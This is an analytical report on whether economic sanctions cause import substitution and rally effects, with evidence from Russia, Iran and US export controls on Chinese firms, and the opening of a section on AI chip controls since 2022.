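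In 2022 the government planned to deliver the first MC-21s in 2024, but it has since postponed them several times. In June 2026 the industry minister put off certification by another year, to the end of 2027 (Lenta.ru, *Завершение сертификации российского самолета перенесли на год*, 2026). The head of the aviation regulator later gave a date of mid-2027 (RIA Novosti, *Росавиация назвала сроки сертификации самолета МС-21*, 2026). Aeroflot, the national airline, has ordered 108 of the jets and expects the first between September and December 2027 (Belkin, *МС-21 для "Аэрофлота"*, 2026).

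Russia may thus end up with a more independent aircraft industry than it would have had without sanctions, which would be real import substitution. But for more than four years it has had no new aircraft to replace its Western jets. Airlines have kept the old jets flying with parts bought through improvised channels. People in the industry told Roslyakov that the fleet would keep shrinking because the MC-21 was unlikely to enter production quickly enough, and a former researcher at Russia's main aerodynamics institute also expected limited production.

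### A rally behind the war

Putin's approval rose sharply after the invasion, as it had after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments* (Elinder, Erixson and Hammar, 2026) compares a Levada poll that ended on 20 February 2022, four days before the invasion, with one that began on 27 March. Approval was 13 percentage points higher in the second poll. The two samples had similar ages, incomes and education, and the paper finds no such change between the same months in 2021 or 2023.

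Russians also became more optimistic about the country's future, more hostile to the West and less interested in emigrating. The rise in approval was similar among rich and poor and among young and old. Moscow was the main exception, with no measurable increase.

The 13 points reflect the combined effect of several events, so they cannot be attributed to sanctions alone. The invasion and the first wave of sanctions both came between the two polls, and every respondent to the second had experienced both. In early March the government also closed much of the remaining independent media and threatened people who spread "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison. To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers would have to compare people who were more and less exposed to them, as some did after 2014.

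The war probably caused most of the rally. Elinder and colleagues found rallies of similar size after Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 and the annexation of Crimea. Western governments imposed no major economic sanctions over Georgia, so a war alone can evidently raise support for a Russian leader this much.

The change in Putin's approval in September 2022 also points to the war as the cause. On 21 September he announced a "partial mobilisation" that called up reservists. Levada's approval figure fell from 83% in August to 77%. People reported more fear and tension, less optimism about the future and less support for the army. All these effects had disappeared within one to five months, and the mobilisation ended on 28 October. Sanctions were in force throughout, so they cannot explain why approval fell and then recovered. The effect of the mobilisation may have been larger than the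 polls showed, because on 30 September Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, which could have won some people back.

Sanctions may still have contributed to the rally. Elinder and colleagues think the sanctions probably helped turn Russians against the West. But in the surveys after 2014, hostility to the West did not measurably raise support for Russia's leaders.

### How much of the support was private

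Russians who opposed the war had good reason to hide it from pollsters in 2022. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tested for this with an online list experiment among 3,000 Russians. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the war, but the list experiment, which hides each person's answer, put support at 61%.

If the estimate is taken at face value, about one in seven people who said they supported the war did not. But list experiments can produce a gap almost this large even when people have little reason to lie, as the test with Fidel Castro showed, so the hidden opposition could be smaller than 10% of the population. Chapkovski and Schaub's participants were also volunteers who used the internet, and may have differed from other Russians in their willingness to speak openly.

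Elinder and colleagues report that Timothy Frye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with surveys from before and after the invasion. Frye's team used list experiments and other indirect questions, and found that direct polls slightly overstated support for the war but mostly reflected what people thought. Opponents of the government did not drop out of the surveys in unusual numbers.

These experiments measured support for the war, not approval of Putin, so they do not show directly how much of the 13-point rise was sincere. For all of it to be false, the share of people hiding their disapproval would have to have grown by 13 points in five weeks. The drop during the mobilisation makes this less likely, since many people then admitted their unhappiness to the same pollsters, under the same laws. Emigration does not explain the rise either. Even if a million people had left Russia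 and all of them had opposed Putin, they would have made up only about 0.7% of the population.

Elinder and colleagues could not follow Levada's respondents beyond April 2023 because Western sanctions prevent them from obtaining newer data. In Levada's published figures, Putin's approval stayed above 80% through 2024 and 2025. Yet about two thirds of Russians told Levada in August 2025 that it was time for peace talks, so many who approved of Putin did not want to keep fighting.

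By October 2026 the economy had worsened. BOFIT expected growth of about 1% for the year, investment had fallen by 10% in the first half, and the government was running its fifth deficit in a row. BOFIT saw no sign of an immediate crisis but warned that the state might have to cut civilian spending or raise taxes again to pay for the war. Sanctions are supposed to create discontent by making people poorer, but on average Russian workers had not yet become poorer. Real wages in the second quarter were still about 4% higher than a year earlier, and nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

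## Iran under long sanctions

Severe Western sanctions on Russia are less than five years old, too recent to show whether import substitution and rally effects last. Iran has faced American sanctions for most of the period since 1979, when the United States embargoed its oil and froze $12 billion of its assets during the hostage crisis. Its factories have kept running and some industries have grown, but its economy has fallen behind those of similar countries, and Iranians have repeatedly protested against their government.

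### From the 2012 sanctions to the 2026 blockade

The UN sanctions that began in 2006 mostly targeted people and companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The 2012 measures hit the whole economy. The United States threatened to punish foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the SWIFT payment system cut off Iranian banks. Oil exports fell from 2.1 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013 (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Nisticò, 2021, *Employment Effects of Economic Sanctions in Iran*).

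In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, which began in January 2016. This met much of what the senders had demanded. But in May 2018 President Donald Trump left the deal and reimposed American sanctions under the name "maximum pressure". A year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits, so the United States had less control over the programme under the new sanctions than under the deal.

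Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That September Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions, and Russia and China urged other countries not to recognise them, according to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. By August 2026 a further war had pushed Iran to the verge of economic collapse (Bezhan, in *Iran Lurching Toward 'Severe Economic Collapse' As War Takes Its Toll*). In late November, with an American naval blockade in force, the dollar passed 3 million rials for the first time (Al-Monitor's *Iran's rial hits record low as inflation tops 85%*, 2026). Consumer prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year earlier, and food prices 112.6% higher, according to official figures in The Levant Files' *Iran Under Economic and Social Duress* (2026). These figures reflect war and blockade as well as sanctions, so they do not measure the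 effect of sanctions alone.

### How much growth Iran lost

It is hard to compare Iran before and after sanctions, because some sanctions have almost always been in force. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, measured their intensity instead. They counted articles about sanctions on Iran in six American and British newspapers and averaged the counts over papers and days. They built one index for the imposition of sanctions and another for their removal, scaled each from 0 to 1, and combined them:

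s = on − 0.4 × off

The weight of 0.4 is an estimate from the data. The combined index reached its maximum of 1 at the end of 2011. Its median was 0.16 from 1989 to 2020, compared with 0.11 around the time of the nuclear deal and 0.63 after the United States left the deal.

They then estimated how the index affected economic growth in the following quarter, while adjusting for conditions in the rest of the world. In the long run, an index of 1 would reduce growth by 3.1 percentage points per quarter. At the median, the annual loss is therefore

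3.1 × 0.16 × 4 ≈ 2 percentage points

Iran's economy grew by about 3% a year over the period and might have grown by 4–5% without sanctions. Over 30 years, a loss of this size would leave the economy about 45% smaller than it would have been. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 3.6 points of growth a year. Manufacturing lost the most, about 2.4 points a year, while farming was hardly affected.

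Newspapers may also write more about sanctions when war seems likely, and the threat of war can itself discourage investment. The method cannot separate the direct damage of sanctions from the damage done by the corruption and mismanagement they encourage. It treats an index of 0.5 as equally harmful in 1990 and 2020, so it cannot show whether sanctions become harder to bear over time, as they did in Rhodesia.

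Sanctions raised inflation mainly by weakening the currency. When the rial lost 1% of its value, consumer prices rose by about 0.16% in the same quarter. But inflation averaged 14.5% a year even under President Mohammad Khatami (1997–2005), when sanctions were light. Laudati and Pesaran blame inflation's persistence on domestic mismanagement.

### The resistance economy

In 2010 Iran's Supreme Leader at the time, Ali Khamenei, announced a "resistance economy", a set of policies to promote local production and reduce dependence on imports. According to Phenomenal World's *Economic Resilience* (2025), the government did little to carry them out until 2018. It then banned imports of more than 1,300 products, partly to save foreign currency. As with Russia's food embargo, the target's own government shut out many foreign competitors.

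*Traders' War Against Trade Walls* (Yousefi and Alaamati, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to estimate that the ban increased evasion by about 20%. It measures evasion by comparing what other countries reported selling to Iran with what Iranian customs recorded. A gap between the two suggests smuggling or false declarations.

Home appliances were the clearest success. Phenomenal World's *Adaptation in the Sanctioned Economy* (2024) gives these figures:

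| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators made in Iran | 1.35 million | 2.7 million |
| Korean brands' share of the refrigerator market | 65% | 8% |
| Washing machines made in Iran | about 900,000 | 1.6 million |
| Korean brands' share of the washing machine market | 77% | 13% |

Iranian clothing chains also expanded after foreign brands left. Carmakers, which needed foreign parts, did worse. Their output fell from 1.5 million vehicles in 2017 to under 800,000 in 2018, and had recovered only to about 1.2 million by 2023.

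Laudati and Pesaran suggest that sanctions may have had other unintended benefits. Non-oil exports grew from $600 million before the 1979 revolution to around $40 billion. Iranian internet companies such as the retailer Digikala and the taxi service Snapp developed without competition from Amazon and Uber, and Iran made advances in missiles. These suggestions are plausible, but they are not results of the paper's model, and online shopping and taxi apps also spread in many countries that were not under sanctions. Some of the gains went to the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime and owns a large business empire.

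### Quality, productivity and jobs

Many of the new appliance makers only assembled parts. Entekhab, the largest, could draw on the supply chain of its Chinese partner, Haier. The 140 companies making refrigerators could produce 10.5 million a year for a market of less than 3 million. Few companies could produce enough to bring down their costs, and many were losing money.

Other factories kept making outdated products. In 2024 the state carmaker Iran Khodro was still producing a Mercedes truck designed more than 60 years earlier, as Batmanghelidj (2024) reports in *The limit of Iran's industrial resilience*. He borrows the economist Branko Milanovic's term for this, "technologically regressive import substitution". Imports of machinery and other capital goods fell from over $20 billion in 2011 to under $8 billion in 2022, and China did not make up the difference. Industrial output grew by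 an average of 13% a year between 2002 and 2012, but by less than 1% a year in the next decade.

*How Do State-Owned Enterprises Adjust During Downturns?* (Ebadi and Toffano, 2022) found that sanctions also reduced manufacturers' revenues, profits and productivity. However, productivity was already falling by 2.6% a year between 2005 and 2011, before the harshest sanctions (Rahmati and Pilehvari, 2019, *The productivity trend in Iran*), so sanctions cannot explain all of the decline.

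Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Nisticò tested whether the loss of foreign competition created jobs, comparing 116 manufacturing industries in 2008–2010 and 2012–2014. In industries with low import shares, a 1-percentage-point drop in imports relative to the home market reduced annual employment growth by about 0.2 points. In the quarter of industries with the highest import shares, the same drop increased it by about 0.1 points. The effects appeared mainly in industries that relied on imported inputs, which suggests that losing parts and machinery hurt many factories more than weaker competition helped them.

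The study estimates that sanctions eliminated almost 18,000 manufacturing jobs in Iran overall. That is a small number for a country of Iran's size and hard to reconcile with the study's other estimate, that employment growth fell by 16.4 percentage points. The study period also ends before the 2018 import ban, which gave appliance makers much stronger protection.

### What relief did to domestic producers

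For appliances, the 2015 deal was a poor test of whether industries that grow under sanctions can survive the return of trade, because Iranian producers had gained little from the sanctions of 2012. European brands cut back their sales, but Korean brands took over much of the market, and Iranian output of refrigerators and washing machines was flat in the years before 2018.

Sanctions relief brought foreign partners back to Iran's vehicle industry. Iran Khodro planned to replace its old truck with modern ones made in a joint venture with the German company Daimler. Iran would still have had a truck industry, with better technology. Daimler pulled out after the United States left the nuclear deal, and the old truck stayed in production.

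Relief lasted less than two and a half years, and many foreign banks stayed away throughout because some American sanctions remained. Investment did not recover, since companies doubted the deal would last. The episode was too short and uncertain to show whether import substitution persists once trade returns.

The appliance makers that grew after 2018 clearly feared the return of trade. In 2021, amid rumours of a prisoner exchange that would release Iranian money held in South Korea, a dozen manufacturers wrote to Khamenei asking him to ensure that no such deal would bring LG and Samsung back. The letter angered the public, and the industry minister later supported lifting the import ban, but the ban was still in force in 2024. Phenomenal World concludes that sanctions had created a business lobby against the market opening that normally comes with sanctions relief.

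This is more direct evidence of such lobbying than the studies of Russia's food embargo offer. But the manufacturers were defending Iran's import ban, not American sanctions. A government can accept sanctions relief, sell its oil again and still protect its appliance makers, so their influence doesn't necessarily stop it from making concessions.

### National pride and trust in the armed forces

Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), in *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, looked for a rally effect in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. They compared answers from 2,667 Iranians surveyed in 2005, before the UN sanctions, with answers from 1,499 surveyed in March and April 2020, under maximum pressure.

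| Answer | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Very proud to be Iranian | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| Strong defence should be the country's main aim | 12.6% | 35.4% |
| A great deal of confidence in the armed forces | 21.4% | 70.2% |
| A great deal of confidence in the government | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| A great deal of confidence in parliament | 12.5% | 19.9% |

After adjusting for any differences between the samples in age, religiosity, income and other characteristics, Farzanegan and Gholipour still found increases of about 18 points in pride, 21 in support for defence and 47 in confidence in the armed forces.

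Farzanegan and Gholipour's regressions cannot isolate the effect of sanctions, because their "sanctions" variable is just the survey year, coded 0 for 2005 and 1 for 2020. It therefore captures everything that changed in Iran over those 15 years. For example, in January 2020, about two months before that year's interviews began, an American strike killed Qasem Soleimani, a popular Iranian general, and huge crowds attended his funeral. Farzanegan and Gholipour accept that their results are associations and not proof of cause, but they still consider sanctions the most likely explanation.

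The average share of people who put defence first rose from 11% to 21.8% across all the countries surveyed, so nearly half of Iran's increase may reflect a wider trend, although the two rounds covered different countries. National pride rose in Iran while the average elsewhere fell slightly. But in Russia, which was also under sanctions by the second round, the share of "very proud" people was 44.2% both times.

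The results are also a poor match for the usual idea of a rally. Confidence in the government rose by only 2 points, while trust in the armed forces more than tripled. The rise in trust could be a response to a military threat, and Soleimani's death would explain it at least as well as economic hardship would. Some people may also have been afraid to criticise the armed forces to an interviewer.

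Rezaeedaryakenari and colleagues, cited by Farzanegan and Gholipour, followed opinion more closely over time by analysing tweets by more than 1,000 influential Iranians from 2016 to 2019. They found that broad sanctions improved attitudes to the government, even among moderate opponents. However, Iran blocks Twitter, and the prominent Iranians who use it may not represent the public.

### Protests and blame

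Any unity that sanctions created among Iranians did not prevent protests. Protests over prices and the economy spread across the country in the winter of 2017–18, while sanctions relief was still in force. In November 2019 a sudden rise in fuel prices set off another wave, and security forces killed hundreds of people. That was only four months before the interviews in which 70% expressed great confidence in the armed forces. In 2022 the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom police had arrested over her headscarf, led to protests demanding an end to the Islamic Republic. Human rights groups say the authorities killed more than 400 protesters in the months that followed.

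An outside attack can produce solidarity that soon fades. Phenomenal World reports that during the bombing of June 2025, truck drivers who had just ended a strike kept shops supplied, and some merchants sold basic goods at cost. But in late December, shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the falling rial. Nationwide protests followed, and security forces violently suppressed them in January 2026.

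Surveys suggest that many Iranians blame their own leaders for economic hardship. In telephone polls for the University of Maryland in 2018 and 2019, a majority said that domestic mismanagement and corruption hurt the economy more than foreign sanctions did. Any fear of criticising the government would have made this majority look smaller than it was.

The government has survived this discontent partly through force and partly by looking after its supporters. Kahalzadeh (2025) argues that Iran's adaptation to sanctions has kept the regime united while the public has suffered, and that the state increasingly uses welfare to reward loyalty.

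## Chinese firms under the 2007 US export rule and the Entity List

Iranian appliance makers grew mainly because their own government banned imports. US export controls on China are a more direct test of import substitution, because the US itself withholds the goods. They are also narrower than the sanctions on Iran, and their main aim is to limit what China can do.

Economists have studied two of these controls closely. A 2007 rule restricted certain goods that China's military could use. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Chinese firms that had imported the goods restricted in 2007 later applied for more patents. Firms on the Entity List shrank, and economists disagree about whether they did more or less research.

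### The goods that dropped off the list

The 2007 rule, known as the China Military Catch-All Rule, required American exporters to get a licence for goods with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would serve a military purpose in China. Small exporters had trouble tracing their customers' links to the army, and many firms avoided any sale that might expose them to a penalty.

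*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies on how officials drew up the rule. A July 2006 draft covered 77 product groups. Officials then reviewed how useful each group was militarily, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 groups, including textile machinery and some measuring instruments, and kept 59, including jet engines, lathes, lasers and optical fibre.

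The study followed about 10,400 firms from 2000 to 2013 and used difference-in-differences to compare exposed firms with comparison firms. Exposed firms had imported items in at least one of the 59 groups before 2007. Comparison firms had imported items in some of the 18 dropped groups but none of the 59.

Exposed firms became 18 percentage points less likely than unexposed firms to import controlled goods from the United States, and the value of those imports fell by 89.5%. Their imports of controlled goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss.

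Some of this fall probably comes from how the study defined its groups. A factory that bought an American lathe in 2004 and didn't need another for ten years would count as having lost imports after 2007. The comparison firms had never imported controlled goods, so they had none to lose. A second test avoids most of this problem by comparing controlled products with dropped ones. It also points to a fall in imports, but its estimates are imprecise because it covers only 77 product groups. The rule probably reduced imports, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the 89.5% figure suggests.

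### More research and more patents

The exposed firms also did more research than the comparison firms after 2007.

| Outcome | Firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patent applications on controlled technologies | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
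| Other patent applications | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

The share of firms doing research rose within two years and stayed higher. The number of patents that the Chinese patent office later granted rose too. The office is supposed to reject inventions that already exist abroad, so simple copying is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

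The percentages in the last column are less solid than the changes in shares. Most firms did no research and had no patents in a typical year, and an ordinary logarithm cannot handle zeros. Liu and colleagues therefore used a similar function:

asinh(y) = log(y + √(y² + 1))

With this function, the result depends on the unit of measurement. If a firm that did no research starts spending 1 million yuan a year, its score rises from 0 to 7.6 when the data are in thousands of yuan, but to 14.5 when they are in single yuan. The estimated increase of 49.1% appears to be based on data in thousands. In single yuan, the same data would give an increase of about 90%. The estimated 89.5% fall in imports also depends on the unit. A safer summary is that about 32% of firms did research before the rule and that exposure raised this share by 3.6 percentage points.

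A harder problem is that the two groups of firms worked in different industries. Electrical machinery was the largest category among the controlled products, while the dropped ones were mostly other machinery and instruments. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Chinese makers of computers and telecommunications equipment outperformed other industries during a patenting boom between 2007 and 2011. Exposed firms might therefore have pulled ahead even without the export rule. The main estimates adjust for each year's differences between counties but not between industries.

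Liu and colleagues ran several checks that reduce this worry. The results barely changed when they adjusted for each industry's trade, tariffs and concentration. They also paired each exposed firm with a comparison firm of similar size, productivity and research history. The increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method, which gives more weight to comparison firms with similar earlier trends, found a significant increase in patents on controlled technologies but not in patents overall. This method required complete records for every firm, so the sample was much smaller.

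The exposed firms probably patented more because of the rule, particularly in the controlled technologies, but patents do not show that the firms could make what they used to import. Their sales fell by about 3% and their capital by about 6% relative to the comparison firms, so the extra research had not made up for the lost goods by 2013. The study leaves open whether that research later led to better products or higher productivity.

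### The supplier channel

A firm that can no longer buy a foreign machine can ask a Chinese machine maker for a replacement instead of inventing one itself. The maker gains a customer that knows exactly what the foreign machine could do and has few other suppliers. If enough firms do this, the maker can spread the cost of a new design over more sales. Import substitution may therefore happen one step up the supply chain, at companies that never bought the controlled goods.

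To look for this effect, Liu and colleagues used tax invoices on sales between Chinese firms to identify 1,321 suppliers that sold to exposed firms and worked in an industry that makes controlled goods. They compared these with 677 suppliers that sold to the comparison firms and worked in industries making the dropped goods. After 2007, the first group's patent applications on controlled technologies rose by 361% relative to the second group's. Neither their other patents nor their research spending rose significantly.

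The 361% increase is large because the starting point was so low. Before 2007 these suppliers each averaged about 0.02 such applications a year, and the estimated increase was about 0.07, or roughly seven more applications a year for every hundred suppliers.

The study design is also weaker for suppliers than for importers. The invoices begin only in 2014, so the supplier result depends on the assumption that firms trading in 2014 had also traded in earlier years. A Chinese lathe maker that developed a good substitute after 2007 would probably have won exposed firms as customers by 2014 and so be in the sample, while one that tried and failed might be missing.

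The choice of patents creates a second bias. The study counted patents on controlled products for both groups, but only the first group worked in industries that make those products. Chinese patenting was growing quickly across industries. If lathe makers and textile machine makers had increased patenting on their own machines at the same rate, the study would have counted only the lathe patents, and the lathe makers would have appeared to respond to the rule. A fairer test would count each group's patents on its own products. The increase began in 2007, which favours the rule as an explanation, but the rule's true effect could be far below 361%.

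Evidence from the Entity List also supports the supplier channel. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, measured share prices from ten days before to ten days after the United States added a Chinese firm to the list. Shares in the firm's Chinese suppliers rose 3.48% more than the market would have predicted, while shares in its American suppliers fell 2.93%. Investors apparently expected Chinese suppliers to win the orders that American suppliers lost. The Chinese suppliers later produced more innovations, led by state-owned companies.

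In Russia after 2022, by contrast, companies that supplied firms hit by the export bans lost revenue. The two findings are compatible, since most of those Russian suppliers probably sold ordinary inputs to customers that were shrinking, while the studies of China mainly cover companies that could replace the missing goods.

### What happened to firms on the Entity List

The Entity List dates from 1997, but before 2018 the United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. In 2024 it added 308, and by January 2026 the list contained more than 1,000 Chinese organisations. Exporters can apply for a licence to supply these organisations, but for most of them officials apply a presumption of denial.

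*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares the financial accounts of 149 firms added to the Entity List with those of other Chinese companies between 2012 and 2024. On average over the five years after a firm was listed, its revenue was 58% lower than expected, its assets 36% lower and its workforce 33% smaller. The losses grew over time, with revenue down 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

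The firms in the study did not become noticeably less able to pay their debts. This is weak evidence that they were safe, because the study included only firms with at least three years of accounts after being named, which excludes any that went bankrupt in the first year. Only 149 of 1,227 named organisations had enough data, so the average may not represent the rest.

The study may also overstate the losses, because a business group can set up a new company that is not on the list and move orders to it. The old company's revenue would then collapse while the group kept most of its sales. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect such moves in their data.

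Hayakawa and Yang found much smaller losses among companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Being named reduced a company's assets by about 6% in the first year and had no significant effect on its income. They counted a whole business group as sanctioned if the United States had named any part of it. This dilutes the effect on the firms actually named but also captures sales that moved to another part of the group. The 58% is therefore best read as the loss to a surviving named company, whose group as a whole could have lost much less.

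### Fewer patents when American partners left

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), examined the patents of firms added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019, matching each with a firm in the same industry that had a similar patent history. Being listed reduced the number of patent applications by 9.9%.

They then adjusted for quality by counting how often later patents cited each patent in its first three years, relative to the average for similar patents. On this measure the loss was 14.0%, so the patents that disappeared were probably better than average. Like Liu and colleagues, they had some firms with no patents in some years. They also found a decline when they used other methods to handle those years, in some cases a larger one.

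The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After they were named, these firms had fewer American co-inventors on their patents. Firms without such partners did not patent less, and by one measure they patented more. In the study, higher patenting was more strongly associated with American collaboration than with European or East Asian collaboration, so a firm that switched partners may not have fully replaced what it lost.

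However, other events may have weakened these partnerships. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also discouraged scientific cooperation. Cao and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole industry, but their equation, as written, has no separate term for unlisted firms with American partners. If patenting fell at all Chinese firms with American partners, some of that fall would look like an effect of the Entity List.

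The controls also hurt Chinese firms that the United States had not named. Those in the same technical fields, and those in fields that build on that technology, applied for somewhat fewer patents. Patenting rose modestly in upstream fields, whose inventions the affected fields use. Cao and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign that controls can stimulate Chinese innovation further up the chain, which is consistent with the supplier channel.

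### Studies that find more research after listing

Several other studies found that named firms increased their research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that firms' research spending relative to their size rose by 16.58% in the year after they were added to the list. Huawei, the best-known firm on the list, raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that named firms filed more patent applications and spent more on research relative to income. The gains came mainly from firms that faced strong competition or high production costs.

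A firm's ratio of research spending to assets can rise without any extra research. A firm that spends 6 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million has a ratio of 6%. If its assets fall to 94 million and its research spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 6.4%. Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6% while research spending did not change significantly. The ratio did not rise significantly in their data either, but they suspect that earlier researchers mistook shrinking firms for more inventive ones.

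This criticism is fair, but the fall in assets can explain only part of the findings. A 6% fall raises the ratio by about 6%, much less than the 16.58% that Hu and colleagues found. They also found an increase in research spending itself, though Hayakawa and Yang object that the study did not adjust for how the United States chooses firms. The fall in assets also can't explain the increase in patent applications that Zhang and colleagues found.

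American officials pick firms that they consider a threat, and these are often technological leaders, which is a serious problem for all these studies. Before 2018, named firms already applied for far more patents than other Chinese firms. Some would probably have expanded their research anyway, which would make the list look like a stimulus. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat being named as an accident that firms could hardly predict. Two other studies, one by Cao and colleagues and one by Hayakawa and Yang, matched named firms with similar ones to reduce this bias, and neither found an overall increase.

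| Study | Firms studied | Research spending | Patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Up, but not in every test | Up |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms named in 2013–2019 | Not measured | Down, especially after adjusting for quality |
| Hu and colleagues | Named manufacturers with traded shares | Up | Little or no change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Named companies with traded shares | Up relative to income | Up |
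| Hayakawa and Yang | Named companies with traded shares | No significant change | Not measured |

### Why the results conflict

The most important difference is probably how much the firms lost. An importer affected by the 2007 rule lost access to certain American goods but could keep buying everything else, and its sales barely fell. A firm on the Entity List can lose nearly all goods, software and technology subject to US export controls at once. It may also lose customers who fear trouble with Washington, along with the income that pays for research. Engineers can work on replacing one missing component, but a firm that loses many at once, along with colleagues abroad, may lack the means to replace them.

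The studies also measured innovation differently. Liu and colleagues included utility models, which are Chinese patents for smaller improvements, in their main figures, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents and weighted them by citations. A firm that responded to controls with many minor adaptations would look more innovative in the first study and perhaps less so in the second. This difference cannot fully explain the studies' differing results, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in granted invention patents.

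*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9–40% in restricted technical fields relative to other fields. A company that expects to sell less in the United States has less reason to patent there, even if its laboratories are as productive as before. A fall in foreign applications may therefore reflect lower expected sales as much as weaker research.

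Firms closer to the technological frontier seem to cope better with export controls. Cao and colleagues measured an industry's closeness to the frontier by China's share of the inventions that Chinese and American firms had filed in the United States, Europe and Japan together. Firms named on the Entity List lost fewer patents in industries where this share was higher, and firms with the most earlier patents also lost less. In the 2007 study, patenting rose more among exposed firms that already had patents. Both results suggest that controls are more likely to stimulate research where firms already know enough to continue alone.

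Government support may explain why research spending held up at firms that were losing assets. Hayakawa and Yang estimate that subsidies to named companies rose by about 23%. The increase went mainly to companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of refusal, while companies whose suppliers might still get a licence built up stocks instead. Hu and colleagues also list subsidies among the reasons for the increase in research they found, and their effect was stronger in state-owned firms. If the state moved money and engineers from other companies to named ones, research could rise at the named firms without rising in China as a whole.

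The increase after 2007 came from private firms, but state-owned firms made up only about 1% of the observations in that study, too few to show how they responded. Among suppliers to firms on the Entity List, by contrast, state-owned companies led the gains, so the Chinese state may have become more active in replacing foreign goods since 2007.

China relied far more on American knowledge in the 2000s than it does now. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them. China's share of that science grew from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, overtaking the American share in 2021. If self-reliance alone decided the outcome, firms added to the Entity List after 2018 should have coped better than importers did in 2007. They did worse on patents, which again suggests that the severity of the restriction mattered more than self-reliance.

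Firms on the Entity List have also had less time to adapt. Liu and colleagues could follow importers for six years after the 2007 rule, but many of the firms in the World Bank study had been on the list for only two or three. Albertson and colleagues found that intangible assets, which include patents and licences, fell sharply at first and began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. They suspect that new patents explain the recovery, but they did not measure research.

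### Cotton yarn and rare earths

Two other episodes show that losing access to foreign goods can stimulate technology. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász studied cotton spinning in the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars. Napoleon banned British goods from 1806, which pushed British yarn onto longer smuggling routes through southern Europe. This protected the north of the empire from British competition much more than the south.

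Juhász compared regions by how much the blockade had lengthened their trade route to London. Between 1803 and 1812, the better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more than the others, and they still had more of it decades after British competition returned with peace. This is stronger evidence of lasting import substitution than any of the Chinese studies yet provides. But French spinners already had access to the new technology, and the blockade kept out competing yarn, so the target's own government provided the protection, as with Russian cheese.

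In the second case, China imposed the restrictions. In 2010 it mined more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and cut its export quotas by about 40%. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, 2025) measured how heavily each industry depended on these metals and compared industries before and after the cut. Outside China, innovation and exports grew more in the industries that depended most on rare earths. Companies found ways to get more out of each kilogram, and other countries began to supply more.

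The manufacturers that lost Chinese rare earths included some of the world's most advanced, and they could still work with one another and buy each other's machines. Like the French spinners, they had the knowledge they needed to respond to the loss of a material. The Chinese firms that patented less after they were put on the Entity List had been working with American inventors, so they lost a source of knowledge as well as goods.

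## AI chip controls on China since 2022

The Entity List restricts sales to named organisations. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, which in practice stopped those sales. Chinese companies now make AI chips in large numbers, and their government has restricted purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. But Chinese AI developers are still short of computing power, and analysts disagree about how much the controls caused China's shift to its own chips.

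### Four years of changing rules

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Its co-founder Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)).

The 2022 rules covered advanced chips and the machines for making them. A chip needed a licence if it was powerful and could exchange data quickly with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips train one model. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same computing power as its best products. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, so these chips needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had about 15% of the computing power of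 the H100, the company's 2022 flagship, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

From 2025, decisions in Beijing mattered as much as those in Washington.

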